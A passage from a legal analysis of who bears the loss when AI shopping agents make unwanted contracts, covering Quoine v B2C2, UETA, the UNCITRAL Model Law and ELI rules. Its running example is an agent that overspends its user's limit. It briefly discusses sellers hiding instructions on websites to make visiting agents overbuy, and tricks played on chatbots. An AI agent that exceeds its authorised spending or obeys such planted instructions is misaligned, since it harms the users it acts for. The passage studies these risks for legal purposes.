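Stern and Greenwood also ask whether people accept the risk of such errors just by using AI agents, because everyone knows that agents make them. Section 154 of the Restatement offers some support, because a person who knows that they lack information and goes ahead anyway bears the risk. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a study in which agents shopping for a mobile phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum about 10% of the time, and closer to 20% with a mid-range budget. Newer agents may do better, but a user could hardly claim that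 such an error was unforeseeable. Still, everyone also knows that clerks mistype orders, and courts sometimes relieve employers of those mistakes. A disclaimer in the developer's terms should not settle the matter, because the seller is not a party to those terms.

The test's last condition can help a user even if the seller suspected nothing. In Donovan v. RRL Corp. (2001), a newspaper's error caused a California car dealer's ad to list a used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. A customer who had no reason to know of the error tried to buy it. The state's supreme court held that there was a contract but let the dealer cancel it, because the dealer would otherwise have had to sell the car for about $9,000 less than it had paid. The dealer still had the car, and the chair firm would have a similar argument if it noticed the error before the seller shipped anything. Its argument would be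 weaker after delivery, when undoing the sale costs $6,000.

Under English and Singaporean common law, a contract is void rather than voidable if one side knows that the other has made a mistake about a term. In Hartog v Colin & Shields (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant the same price per piece, which made the skins far too cheap. The buyer could not enforce the deal because the earlier negotiations and the custom of the trade had made the mistake obvious. In Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com (2005), a Singapore website offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The court found that the buyers knew the price was wrong and held the contracts void.

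The mistake has to concern a term of the contract, though, not just a person's reasons for agreeing. The Singapore Court of Appeal illustrated this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) with an English case, *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008). A company settled a claim about delays in unloading a ship. Its employee had used the wrong date for when unloading ended, and the other side's employee noticed and kept quiet. The settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms.

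That distinction could hurt users of AI agents. The firm can say it was mistaken about the quantity, which is a term. The seller can reply that both sides' records show 80 chairs, and that the firm's real mistake was to assume its agent would follow instructions.

Singapore also allows some relief in equity, a branch of law that developed to soften the common law's results. English courts probably have no such power for unilateral mistakes.

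| | What the other side must have known | What the mistake must concern | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | That the stated term was a mistake; a buyer cannot ignore an obvious one | A term | Void |
| Singapore, common law | The same, including by deliberately looking away | A term | Void |
| Singapore, equity | Enough for a reasonable person to realize, and the party must also have acted unconscionably | A term, possibly more | Voidable |
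| United States | Enough to give it reason to know, or nothing if enforcement would be unconscionable | A basic assumption | Voidable |

### Quoine v B2C2

*Quoine* is the leading case on how these rules apply when nobody on either side knew that a contract was being made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other customers can trade. One of its programs set the prices for these offers using data from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to the data and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

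Another trader, B2C2, used software that calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The software could not run without any orders, so Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote it, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market price at the time of the trades was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April, the shortage of orders distorted Quoine's automatic valuation of its customers' accounts. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the system treated their collateral as too small to cover the loans. The system began buying ether for them at the best price available so that they could repay. Once it had used up the cheaper offers, only B2C2's fallback price was left. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. One of the buyers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin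 in its account.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back out of B2C2's account. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, relying on the exchange's term that filled orders were irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk warning on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value." The judges held that the warning was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not given its customers enough notice of it. Quoine therefore had to show that the trades themselves were void or voidable. It argued that the two buyers had believed they were paying close to the market price.

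Four of the five judges rejected this argument. They thought the buyers had made no mistake about a term, since both sides' programs had worked as designed and produced the price. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly. As in Statoil, an assumption of that kind did not affect the contract.

The majority added that B2C2 had not known of any mistake. Since no person took part in the trades, they asked what the programmer, Boonen, knew. Quoine had to show that he wrote the program knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and that he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The majority would also have counted anything that he or anyone else running the program learned before the trades, so a trader who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having been innocent when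 he wrote the code.

On the evidence, Boonen had not done this. He had first set the fallback price much higher, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he chose it mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a sale at that price unlikely and knew nothing about the passwords. At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown." The majority held that what he realized by then came too late to matter, and that the email suggested surprise rather than a successful plan. Quoine was liable for breach of contract, with damages to be settled later. The trial judge had refused to order it to hand over the bitcoin itself after the price rose steeply.

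Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Such a trader would have concluded that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen's own email showed. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. He objected that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because a programmer would have to foresee the particular accident or believe that every possible sale at the fallback price would be a mistake.

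Mance preferred to treat the trades as voidable because a court could then protect anyone who had bought the bitcoin in the meantime. B2C2's software had in fact resold slightly under a third of it on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, although nobody argued that those sales should prevent cancellation.

The majority's result is easier to defend than its test. Quoine had caused the problem, had promised its customers that trades were final, and could have written a clear right to cancel into its terms. But the test would have given the same answer if nobody had been at fault, as in Mance's example of a mouse eating through a cable. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *Contract Law and Technological Disruption*, also criticize the decision at length.

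### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input and cannot develop their own responses. It made sense to ask why Boonen chose 10 bitcoin, because he had typed that number into B2C2's software. An AI agent built on a language model has no such line of code. If the randomness in its word choice is switched off, it will mostly repeat its answers, so it can nearly meet the first half of the definition. But its developers still cannot list in advance what it will do, and the second half matters more because the test is based on foresight.

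This may not matter for the chair order. The firm made the mistake, so the court would ask what the seller knew. The seller's checkout is probably an ordinary program, and whoever wrote it had no reason to think that only mistaken buyers order 80 chairs, so the firm would lose.

The test works poorly when the AI agent acts for the side that benefits. Suppose a seller mistakenly lists $500 chairs at $5, and a buyer's AI agent, told to look for good deals, orders 80 of them for $400. If a human buyer had recognized the error, the contract would be void in Singapore, as it was for the people who ordered the S$66 printers. But the engineers who trained the model never thought about chairs, and the buyer did not know about the price. If the court looks only at what these people knew, the buyer keeps $40,000 worth of chairs. Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, warned after the trial that the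 doctrine would not cover automated traders if it depended on what people know at the moment of contracting. The majority's answer was to look at what the programmer knew, which helps only if a programmer made the relevant choice.

The test would still cover a buyer who told the agent to search for pricing errors and order before sellers noticed, but not one whose agent did the same without being told to. Even if the agent wrote "this price is probably an error" in its log just before placing the order, that sentence would count for little on the majority's approach unless a person had read it in time. If agency law applied, the agent's knowledge would normally count as the principal's, but courts that treat software as a tool cannot easily use that rule.

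Mance's approach works better because it does not depend on finding a programmer. Any reasonable buyer would see that $5 was an error. Its weakness is that the outcome is uncertain when the price is less extreme, as with the $14,000 paid for the van, because a court would have to decide whether a reasonable trader would have suspected a mistake. That uncertainty seems acceptable, since courts already make such judgments about human buyers.

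No court has to extend the majority's test to AI agents. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own." *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, a study of Singapore's rules on unilateral mistake, examines this question for systems that run without human involvement and whose workings are hard to inspect.

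### Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

Every American state except New York has also adopted a model law that covers errors in electronic contracts, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). Section 10 applies to a change or error in an electronic record that occurs in a transmission between the parties. According to the official comments, it is a change if the buyer's system turns an order for 100 widgets into 1,000, and an error if the buyer types 1,000 by accident.

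Paragraph 1 applies if the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If only one party follows the procedure, and the procedure would have revealed the problem, that party can cancel. The rule covers companies as well as individuals, and errors by machines as well as by people. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests that a shopper and a retailer could agree on a spending limit for the shopper's AI agent as such a procedure.

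The chair firm might use paragraph 1 if its account terms required the finance manager's signature on orders above $10,000 and the seller's system failed to check for one. The seller would answer that the firm had not followed the procedure either, since its agent sent the order unsigned. A limit the firm had agreed only with its bank or the agent's developer would not count, because the seller never agreed to it.

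Paragraph 2 gives individuals a separate right to cancel. Suppose a shopper who wants one self-heating mug types 100 on a seller's website. She can cancel if she meets all of these conditions:

- The transaction was automated, meaning that nobody on at least one side would ordinarily review it, and it involved an individual. The Act uses "person" for people and companies alike, so "individual" means a human being.
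- She made the error herself, in dealing with the electronic agent of another person. An electronic agent is a program that acts without human review, and the seller's website qualifies.
- The website gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. If a confirmation page showed 100 mugs and she clicked through it, paragraph 2 does not apply.
- When she learns of the error, she promptly tells the seller about it and adds that she did not intend to be bound by the order.
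- She takes reasonable steps to return the mugs, following the seller's reasonable instructions, or destroys them if the seller asks.
- She has not used the mugs or received any benefit from them. The comments add that someone who bought information by mistake may be unable to cancel after seeing it, because she cannot give back what she has learned.

If neither paragraph 1 nor paragraph 2 applies, paragraph 3 leaves the matter to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract. Paragraph 4 prevents the parties from contracting out of paragraphs 2 and 3.

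### Whose mistake does section 10 cover?

Suppose the shopper asks her own AI agent for one mug, and it orders 100. Stern and Greenwood use almost this example and read paragraph 2 as letting customers reverse the purchase if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it similarly. If they are right, users in 49 states have a right to cancel that no seller or developer can remove by contract.

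The text does not support this reading. Paragraph 2 requires an error "made by the individual," and here the software made it. The comments explicitly limit the paragraph to human error and leave errors by the electronic agent to paragraph 1 or the general law of mistake. Paragraph 2 also requires the individual to have dealt with the electronic agent of "another person." The comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so the shopper's AI agent is her own. The Illinois General Assembly's *Effect of change or error* keeps the same wording.

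The best reply is that a shopping agent such as ChatGPT belongs to its developer, so a user who gives it a badly worded instruction has made an error in dealing with another person's software. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and receives 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. If that instruction counts as the user's own error, paragraph 2 might seem to apply.

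The remaining conditions, however, make sense only if the electronic agent belongs to the seller. The user has to notify "the other person" and return what that person supplied. If that person were the developer, the user would have to return dog food to a company that never sold it. The conditions' purpose also fits only a seller's agent. According to the comments, they are meant to encourage businesses that use electronic agents to add confirmation steps. A seller can add a confirmation page to its own checkout, but it cannot make someone else's AI agent show that page to its user.

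Other commentators are more careful. Proskauer suggests only that section 10 may be relevant to misread instructions and similar errors, and otherwise expects the contract and the law of mistake to govern. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes paragraph 2 as relief for an individual who errs while interacting with an electronic agent. The Act's drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and invited courts to interpret "electronic agent" with such programs in mind. That could bring more software under the Act, but the software's error would still not count as the individual's.

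A user whose own agent orders 100 mugs must therefore rely on paragraph 1 or on the ordinary law of mistake, under which she will often lose against a seller who did not notice the mistake. Stern and Greenwood's advice that developers should let users review and correct purchases is still good, but it does not follow from paragraph 2. Matt Smith, who received 72 unwanted eggs, would probably fail on either reading if he did check out the cart himself, because the checkout presumably gave him a chance to remove them.

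The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) lets the individual "void" the effect of the record, where the model law uses "avoid." The difference in wording probably doesn't matter, because the individual still has to choose to cancel.

### When somebody tricks the agent

A user has a stronger case if the seller caused the mistake by lying. Fraud makes a contract voidable, generally even if the buyer was careless to believe the lie. If a seller describes plastic chairs as leather and an AI agent orders them for that reason, the user should be able to cancel.

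The seller's false description may count as fraud even though only a program read it, because otherwise businesses would be free to lie to each other's software. In Renault UK v FleetPro (2007), a broker ordered cars through Renault's computer system using a discount meant for members of an airline pilots' union, although hardly any of the buyers were members. The English judge saw no objection in principle to treating a false statement to a machine as fraud on the company that used the machine.

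A seller could also hide instructions on its website that cause visiting AI agents to buy more than their users want. An instruction is not obviously a false statement, so it is harder to treat as fraud. But a seller who plants one knows that the user never agreed to the result, so it could not claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. The user could also plead a mistake that the seller knew about. Customers who trick a seller's chatbot, as in the case of the $1 Chevrolet, face the same objections.

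The outcome changes if an outsider tricks the agent and the seller knows nothing about it. Suppose someone posts a false report that a popular chair is about to go out of production, and the firm's AI agent orders 80 from an honest seller. The majority in Quoine considered a similar case, in which one person's lie leads another to accept an offer from an innocent third party, and could not see how the lie would undo the contract. The firm would have to pay for the chairs and try to recover its loss from whoever posted the report.

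American law gives the firm slightly more time. Under section 164 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an outsider's lie can make the contract voidable until the other side, acting in good faith and with no reason to know of the lie, has given value or materially relied on the deal. The firm might still be able to cancel if it discovers the false report within the hour, but probably not once the seller has shipped the chairs. If the order also exceeded the agent's limit, the firm can argue that the agent lacked authority, since an outsider's lie does not increase what the firm allowed the agent to spend.

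## Rules written for automated contracting

Some legislatures and law reform bodies have written rules for contracts that software makes. The American statutes are about 25 years old and settle less than they appear to. Newer texts from the United Nations and the European Law Institute deal directly with software that does something its user did not expect, but they are proposals that few if any countries have made law.

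### The American statutes

Besides section 10 on errors, UETA has two sections on how software makes contracts. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one, as when a shopper clicks through a website. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The firm with $40,000 worth of unwanted chairs therefore cannot escape the order just by showing that two computers agreed to it without human review.

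But section 14 establishes only that a contract of this kind is possible, not that a particular order binds a particular user. Section 9 comes closer by making an electronic record attributable to a person if it "was the act of the person," and the comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. They give the example of a computer programmed to order goods when stock information falls within set parameters. That example is easy because the computer followed its owner's instructions, whereas the chair order broke the firm's limit.

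Since the comments treat an electronic agent as its user's tool, a court would probably attribute the chair order to the firm anyway. But the second part of section 9 leaves the effect of the order to the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law, so the firm could still argue that the seller knew about the limit or that the order for 80 chairs was a mistake.

Section 9 lets a seller use a security procedure, such as a password check, to prove who sent an order. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes a stronger version, in which an AI agent carries a verifiable record of the authority its user gave it. A password shows that the order for the chairs came through the firm's account, but not what the firm had allowed the agent to buy.

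The federal statute, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN), matters most in New York, which has not adopted UETA. Under section 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The Act does not define "legally attributable," so a court must use other law to decide whether the chair order counts as the firm's act. Section 101(h) removes only the objection that a machine placed the order.

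A court would probably look for that other law in agency law or in the view that software is a tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a language model cannot consent to be anyone's agent, although the organization that deploys it has configured it, given it credentials and presented it to the public. Those facts closely resemble a grant of authority, but neither statute settles whether a court should treat them as one.

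### Whose act is it? Article 7 of the UN Model Law

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. The accompanying Guide to Enactment (UNCITRAL, 2025) explains how the drafters meant each article to work.

The Model Law applies to any computer system that can act without a person necessarily reviewing or intervening. It expressly includes "non-deterministic" systems, whose output nobody can predict in a particular case. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" so as not to imply that software has a will of its own. Under article 5, as under UETA, a contract is not invalid just because no human reviewed it.

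Article 7 then determines whose act an output is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the output counts as the act of "the person who uses the system for that purpose." Courts may not reject this attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

Users do not have to know what the system is doing at each step. According to the Guide, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. It can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, as well as the type of contract and the usual practice in the trade. For the chair order, all of these point to the firm, even if the agent runs on the developer's servers. The Guide distinguishes the person who uses a system from a company that operates it as a service, and leaves any claim the user has against that company to other law.

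The words "for that purpose" may give the firm an argument against attribution. If it had asked its AI agent only to compare prices, it could argue that it was not using the system to buy anything. The seller would answer that the firm is objecting to an unexpected outcome, which is not enough to avoid attribution. Under the Guide, every output must also be attributed to a person, never to the system, and no one is a better candidate than the firm. A court would probably side with the seller on attribution, though the firm's argument is reasonable.

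Losing it would not necessarily cost the firm $40,000. In the Guide, attribution means identifying the person behind an output, and the consequences are a separate matter. For example, a letter on the firm's notepaper may clearly come from the firm without committing it to anything. Article 7 also leaves the firm free to rely on the law of mistake.

The article does not displace agency law either. The Guide mentions that the person to whom an output is attributed may be using the system on someone else's behalf. If an office manager runs the AI agent for the firm, a court might attribute the order to the manager and then ask whether the manager had authority to spend $40,000. The $10,000 limit would then be relevant again, at least against a seller who knew it also applied to the manager.

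UNCITRAL also considered a rule on what a party knows or intends when a machine acts for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, which resembles the majority's approach in *Quoine*. The drafters dropped the idea because national laws differ so much, and left the matter to judges.

### Article 8: outputs the user did not expect

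UNCITRAL put all of article 8 in square brackets, which means countries can adopt the Model Law without it. The Guide describes a disagreement behind this. Some participants thought existing law could already deal with unexpected outputs and worried that a new rule would interfere with it. Others thought such a rule would help countries whose law had gaps.

The article starts from the principle that businesses bear the risk of the systems they use. It then makes an exception. The other party cannot rely on an output if two conditions are both met:

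- The user could not reasonably have expected the output.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The second condition decides most versions of the chair order. If the seller saw an ordinary order from an established account, it had no reason to think the firm was surprised, and article 8 does not help the firm. If the account terms recorded the $10,000 limit, the seller should have realized something was wrong. A false report posted by an outsider would not release the firm from a contract with an honest seller, because the Guide requires both conditions even when third-party interference causes the unexpected output.

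The first condition could cause trouble for users even against a seller who knew. A seller could argue that users should expect the occasional oversized order because AI agents are well known to overspend sometimes. If courts accepted this, article 8 would protect users least against the most error-prone systems. The Guide offers some help by applying the test to the particular action, not errors in general, and by cautioning against giving too much weight to technical information that the user could not readily understand. It also records a suggestion that an action is unexpected if the user, knowing of it in advance, would have refused the contract or accepted only fundamentally different terms. An order for four times as many chairs as the firm wanted seems to meet that test.

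Unlike the English and Singaporean law of mistake, article 8 does not require the user to prove a mistake about a term of the contract. It is enough that the output surprised the user and that the other party should have realized this. Under the Guide, the test is what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have known, so it can also work when only software was monitoring the transaction.

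However, the article applies only to automated outputs. Suppose a seller's pricing software lists $500 chairs at $5. Article 8 could stop a buyer from relying on that price. If a clerk typed the same price, the seller would need the ordinary law of mistake, which might give a different result. The Guide acknowledges that this departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same rules whatever the medium. This inconsistency is a drawback, though probably a small one where national law already protects people from obvious pricing errors.

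Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on the output, which the Guide describes as letting the user disavow it. The article does not expressly make the contract void or voidable, and it does not stop the user from relying on the output. If the price of chairs rose, the firm could apparently hold the seller to the order. This resembles an unauthorized contract awaiting ratification, except that article 8 sets no deadline. The seller has less cause for complaint than in the copper example because it knew or should have known that the order was a surprise to the firm and could have asked before shipping.

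The parties can contract out of article 8. An exchange or marketplace whose rules make every trade final could therefore remove the protection for all its users. The Guide also preserves rules with the opposite effect, such as those of trading platforms that reverse erroneous transactions.

### Has any country enacted the Model Law?

No country appears to have adopted UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, at least not clearly. *From Code to Consent*, Kern's 2026 review of the Model Law, found no national adoption to study, which is unsurprising after two years. More than 90 states have enacted laws based on UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which dates from 1996. UNCITRAL's list includes US states that adopted UETA, because it considers UETA to have been influenced by the 1996 text.

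A Mauritian Act of May 2026 comes close to the 2024 Model Law by recognizing contracts formed through "automated message systems" (Government Gazette of Mauritius, 2026). But that phrase comes from a 2005 UN convention, and the Model Law uses "automated system" instead. The Act may therefore owe more to the convention, which has no equivalent of the Model Law's article 8.

The United Arab Emirates passed a law on trading by modern technological means in 2023, before the Model Law. Kern reads it as giving the technology itself legal capacity while making the business owner liable for what the technology does. If that reading is right, the UAE has gone further than UNCITRAL, which treats software as a tool without legal personality. The result for the chair firm would be much the same, since it would still be liable for the order.

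Two other projects could spread the Model Law indirectly. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a 2025 template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the Model Law. In May, UNCITRAL (2026) also outlined a plan to merge its six texts on electronic commerce into a single model statute with a chapter on automated contracting. A country that updated its e-commerce law from the merged text might adopt these rules without deciding separately about AI agents.

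Uneven adoption would also create problems. Kern imagines a buyer whose AI agent orders parts from a foreign seller. Both countries may accept that software can make contracts, yet one may let the buyer disown an unexpected order and the other may not. Kern adds that a party can invoke the law of its own country to deny that it agreed. But the European Union allows this only where it would be unreasonable to judge the party's conduct under the law governing the contract.

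Businesses can adopt the Model Law by contract without waiting for legislation. Kern proposes a one-sentence clause that applies it to any use of automated systems under the contract. Because article 8 is optional, the clause should state whether it includes that article. Kern also suggests copying articles 1 and 5 to 8 into the contract, which would make clear that article 8 applies, but thinks small firms may struggle to negotiate good terms on attribution.

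### The European Law Institute's rules for consumers

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit body that proposes reforms of European law, published its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in May 2025. The rules cover digital assistants, ELI's term for AI agents that help consumers make contracts with businesses. Like the UN Model Law, the rules have no legal force of their own.

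Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, explained Article 6 at an event summarized in the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). To keep the consumer in control, the article requires the supplier either to build the assistant so that it follows a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let the consumer opt out entirely.

Under a confirmation model, the assistant buys nothing until the consumer approves. ChatGPT Wallet already works this way. Under an objection model, the assistant tells the consumer what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the consumer stops it. This is faster but protects only people who see the message in time. Geoffrey Fowler was away from his computer when Operator bought his eggs, so he would probably have missed an alert giving him ten minutes to object. The opt-out presumably lets consumers give up both checks, which would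 suit someone who approves a budget in advance and does not want a notice for each purchase.

Article 6 imposes duties on the supplier of the assistant, not on the shop. A shop usually cannot tell whether the assistant asked its user for confirmation, so cancelling the sale only because the assistant failed to ask would be harsh on the shop. Whether the consumer has to pay depends more on article 22.

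According to ELI's summary, article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, for example by malfunctioning or doing more than it should. If a consumer asks for one self-heating mug and the assistant orders 100, the order would probably not be attributed to the consumer.

ELI's article 22 limits attribution itself, whereas article 7 of the UN Model Law first attributes an unexpected output to the user and leaves any relief to article 8 or other law. ELI's summary also mentions no requirement that the trader knew or should have known about the problem, the condition that usually defeats the user's claim under article 8. If article 22 has no such requirement, an honest mug seller could have to take back 99 mugs that it had good reason to think someone wanted.

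Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern at the event, questioning whether the rules were fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also doubted that ELI had avoided agency law. The rules treat assistants as tools, but in her view they have features that make the assistants look like agents. She has a point, because an assistant can go beyond its instructions and its owner's reasonable expectations in a way that an ordinary tool cannot. Article 22 seems to bring back limits on authority under another name, but without the protection that apparent authority gives the other party.

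Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who works on digital law, praised the rules because they make contracts made by AI more certain. But he warned that some of the obligations were too rigid and could hold back innovation. Tang had a similar worry about suppliers' liability. It is hard to know how serious these concerns are, since neither speaker appears to have given a figure for what the obligations would cost.

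Sørensen replied by emphasizing transparency, accountability and strong protection for consumers. This does not fully answer Tang, because protecting consumers explains why they should not pay for a malfunction, but not why the shop should. A better justification might be that shops can spread the cost over many sales and consumers cannot, or that the shop could recover its loss from the supplier under the separate rules on supplier liability. The cost-spreading argument is weaker for a small shop that gets one ruinous order.

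In *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, Twigg-Flesner (2025), another drafter, recommends the rules as a template for UK consumer law. The EU has not decided what to do. The *Artificial Intelligence* page of MLex, a regulatory news service, lists options ranging from putting the UN Model Law into EU legislation to publishing model contract terms.

### The draft terms for businesses

The European Law Institute (ELI) and UNCITRAL are now writing such terms together. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that ELI has neither approved nor adopted. It is version 7, dated 28 May, and appears to be the latest public version. The project is due to end in March 2027, according to ELI's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, so the wording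 may change considerably.

The terms are for businesses that trade with each other repeatedly or through the same online platform. Businesses that trade repeatedly would put them in a framework agreement, which sets the rules for later orders. A platform would put them in the conditions that all its users accept. The terms would not cover a firm's one-time purchase of chairs from an unfamiliar website, unless the purchase went through a platform that used them.

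The starting point is that each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties can then make an exception for an "unexpected outcome," for which the draft offers three definitions:

- **Definition A** covers an action outside the purposes or parameters stated in the contract between the parties.
- **Definition B** covers an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the type of system and its purposes under the contract.
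- **Definition C** covers an action that departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set, in accordance with the contract.

The choice of definition matters most when the user's limit is private. Suppose the framework agreement allows automated orders for office furniture without stating a maximum, but the firm limits its AI agent to $10,000. The $40,000 order for chairs is not an unexpected outcome under definition A, because chairs are furniture. Under definition B, the answer depends on whether orders of that size are normal between these parties. Under definition C, the order is probably unexpected, even though the seller could not have known about the limit. If the agreement states the $10,000 limit, the order is unexpected under A and C, and almost certainly under B.

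Definition A is the safest for sellers because they can compare each order with a document they have signed. Definition C is the most convenient for users because they can change their limits without negotiating, but it also gives them a reason to set low limits and see which oversized orders turn out well. The draft partly guards against this by requiring each party to match its system's settings to the contract's parameters. That requirement has little effect if the contract contains no figure.

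A party may also use a different system from the one the contract permits. For example, a supplier might accept automated orders from a firm's tested purchasing agent, and the firm might then replace that agent with a cheaper one. The draft offers three responses: the contract's terms may not cover the new agent's orders, the firm may be in breach, or the firm may bear the effects of the orders and compensate the supplier for its losses. With the third, the parties can also bar the firm from claiming that an outcome was unexpected. That seems a sensible penalty, since the supplier never agreed to take a risk on the replacement.

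### Options A to D

The draft gives the parties four lettered options for dealing with an unexpected outcome. These are separate from the lettered definitions, and the parties can combine most of them.

Under option A, the user does not bear the legal effects of an unexpected outcome and does not have to object or give notice. This is the closest of the four options to treating the act as void, though the term expressly releases only the user. But option A does not provide for the user to accept the order later, so a firm that decided to keep the chairs would be safer making a new contract.

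Option B is much weaker than a right to cancel. The order binds the user, who can promptly object that the order could not reasonably have been expected. Both parties then review what happened and may decide that the order should not bind the user. The drafters' comment makes clear that releasing the user requires the other party's agreement. The chair seller has no reason to agree for free, since taking the chairs back costs it $6,000. It might agree if the firm offered $8,000, but the firm could have made that offer without option B. The main benefit of option B is that the two sides have to talk early, possibly before the chairs leave the warehouse.

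Under Option C, an unexpected order does not bind the user, who must promptly notify the other party of the refusal. The user can instead accept the order, also by prompt notice. The order therefore closely resembles an unauthorized contract awaiting ratification. The draft does not provide for a user who gives neither notice. The wording suggests that the order still does not bind a silent user, but a seller could argue that the user must give notice to avoid being bound. The drafters could settle this by treating silence as refusal, as German law does once the other party has demanded an answer.

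Option D treats silence as acceptance, so the order binds the user unless they give prompt notice. In practice this is a voidable contract with a short deadline, though under the draft's wording the user is not bound until the deadline passes.

| | Before any notice | If the user never responds | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Does not bind the user | Still does not bind | Void, as far as the user is concerned |
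| Option B | Binds the user | Binds | Binding, unless both sides agree to cancel |
| Option C | Does not bind the user | Unclear, probably does not bind | Unauthorized, awaiting the user's choice |
| Option D | Does not bind the user | Binds | Voidable |

The draft does not define "prompt", and a lot depends on its meaning. Suppose the AI agent orders the chairs on a Monday, nobody reads the seller's receipt, and the firm discovers the order when the chairs arrive the following Monday and objects that afternoon. The firm has acted promptly if time runs from discovery, but if it runs from the order or the receipt, the firm is probably a week late and option D makes it pay. UETA's right to cancel runs from when the individual learns of the error. The same rule would make sense here, but only for firms that check their orders reasonably often, because otherwise it would reward firms that never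 check.

Although the project's stated aim is to reflect the substance of the UN Model Law, the draft departs from it on unexpected outcomes, because none of the four options depends on what the other party knew or should have known. A business can reasonably accept a risk that the law would not impose, especially for a higher price. But a seller who joins a platform and clicks through its conditions may not notice that it has accepted the risk of every buyer's private settings. Option D with definition A seems the best default for ordinary trade, since the seller can see the limit and soon learns whether the order stands. A buyer whose staff rarely check orders would understandably prefer option A.

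### The chair order under each set of rules

The following table shows who bears the loss, before any claim against the developer, if the seller has delivered the chairs and the firm objects promptly. As before, the firm loses $12,000 if it keeps the chairs, and the seller loses $6,000 if it takes them back.

| Rules | The seller could not see the $10,000 limit | The seller knew about the limit |
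|---|---|---|
| UETA and E-SIGN | Firm, through apparent authority or because the software is its tool | Seller under agency law; firm on the tool view, unless it proves a mistake |
| UN Model Law without article 8 | Usually the firm, depending on national law | Depends on national law on agency and mistake |
| UN Model Law with article 8 | Usually the firm | Seller, if the firm could not reasonably have expected the order |
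| ELI Model Rules, if the buyer were a consumer | Probably the seller | Seller |
| Draft terms, option A, C or D | Firm under definition A; probably the seller under definition C | Seller, if the limit is in the contract |
| Draft terms, option B | Firm, unless the seller agrees to cancel | Firm, unless the seller agrees to cancel |

In the first column, the rules that favor the firm also produce the smaller total loss, but only because of the figures in the example. If the seller had made the chairs to order and could resell them for only $20,000, returning them would lose $20,000, while the firm's resale would still lose $12,000. None of these rules depends on which side can dispose of the goods at a smaller loss.

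These rules also help little once somebody has resold the goods. The American statutes and the UN Model Law have no rule for a later buyer such as the florist with the van, and the options in the business terms, according to their drafters, affect only the parties to the contract. If the firm that sold the van had agreed on option A with the trader, it could disown the sale against the trader, but ordinary property law would still decide whether the florist could keep the van.

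## Getting the money and goods back

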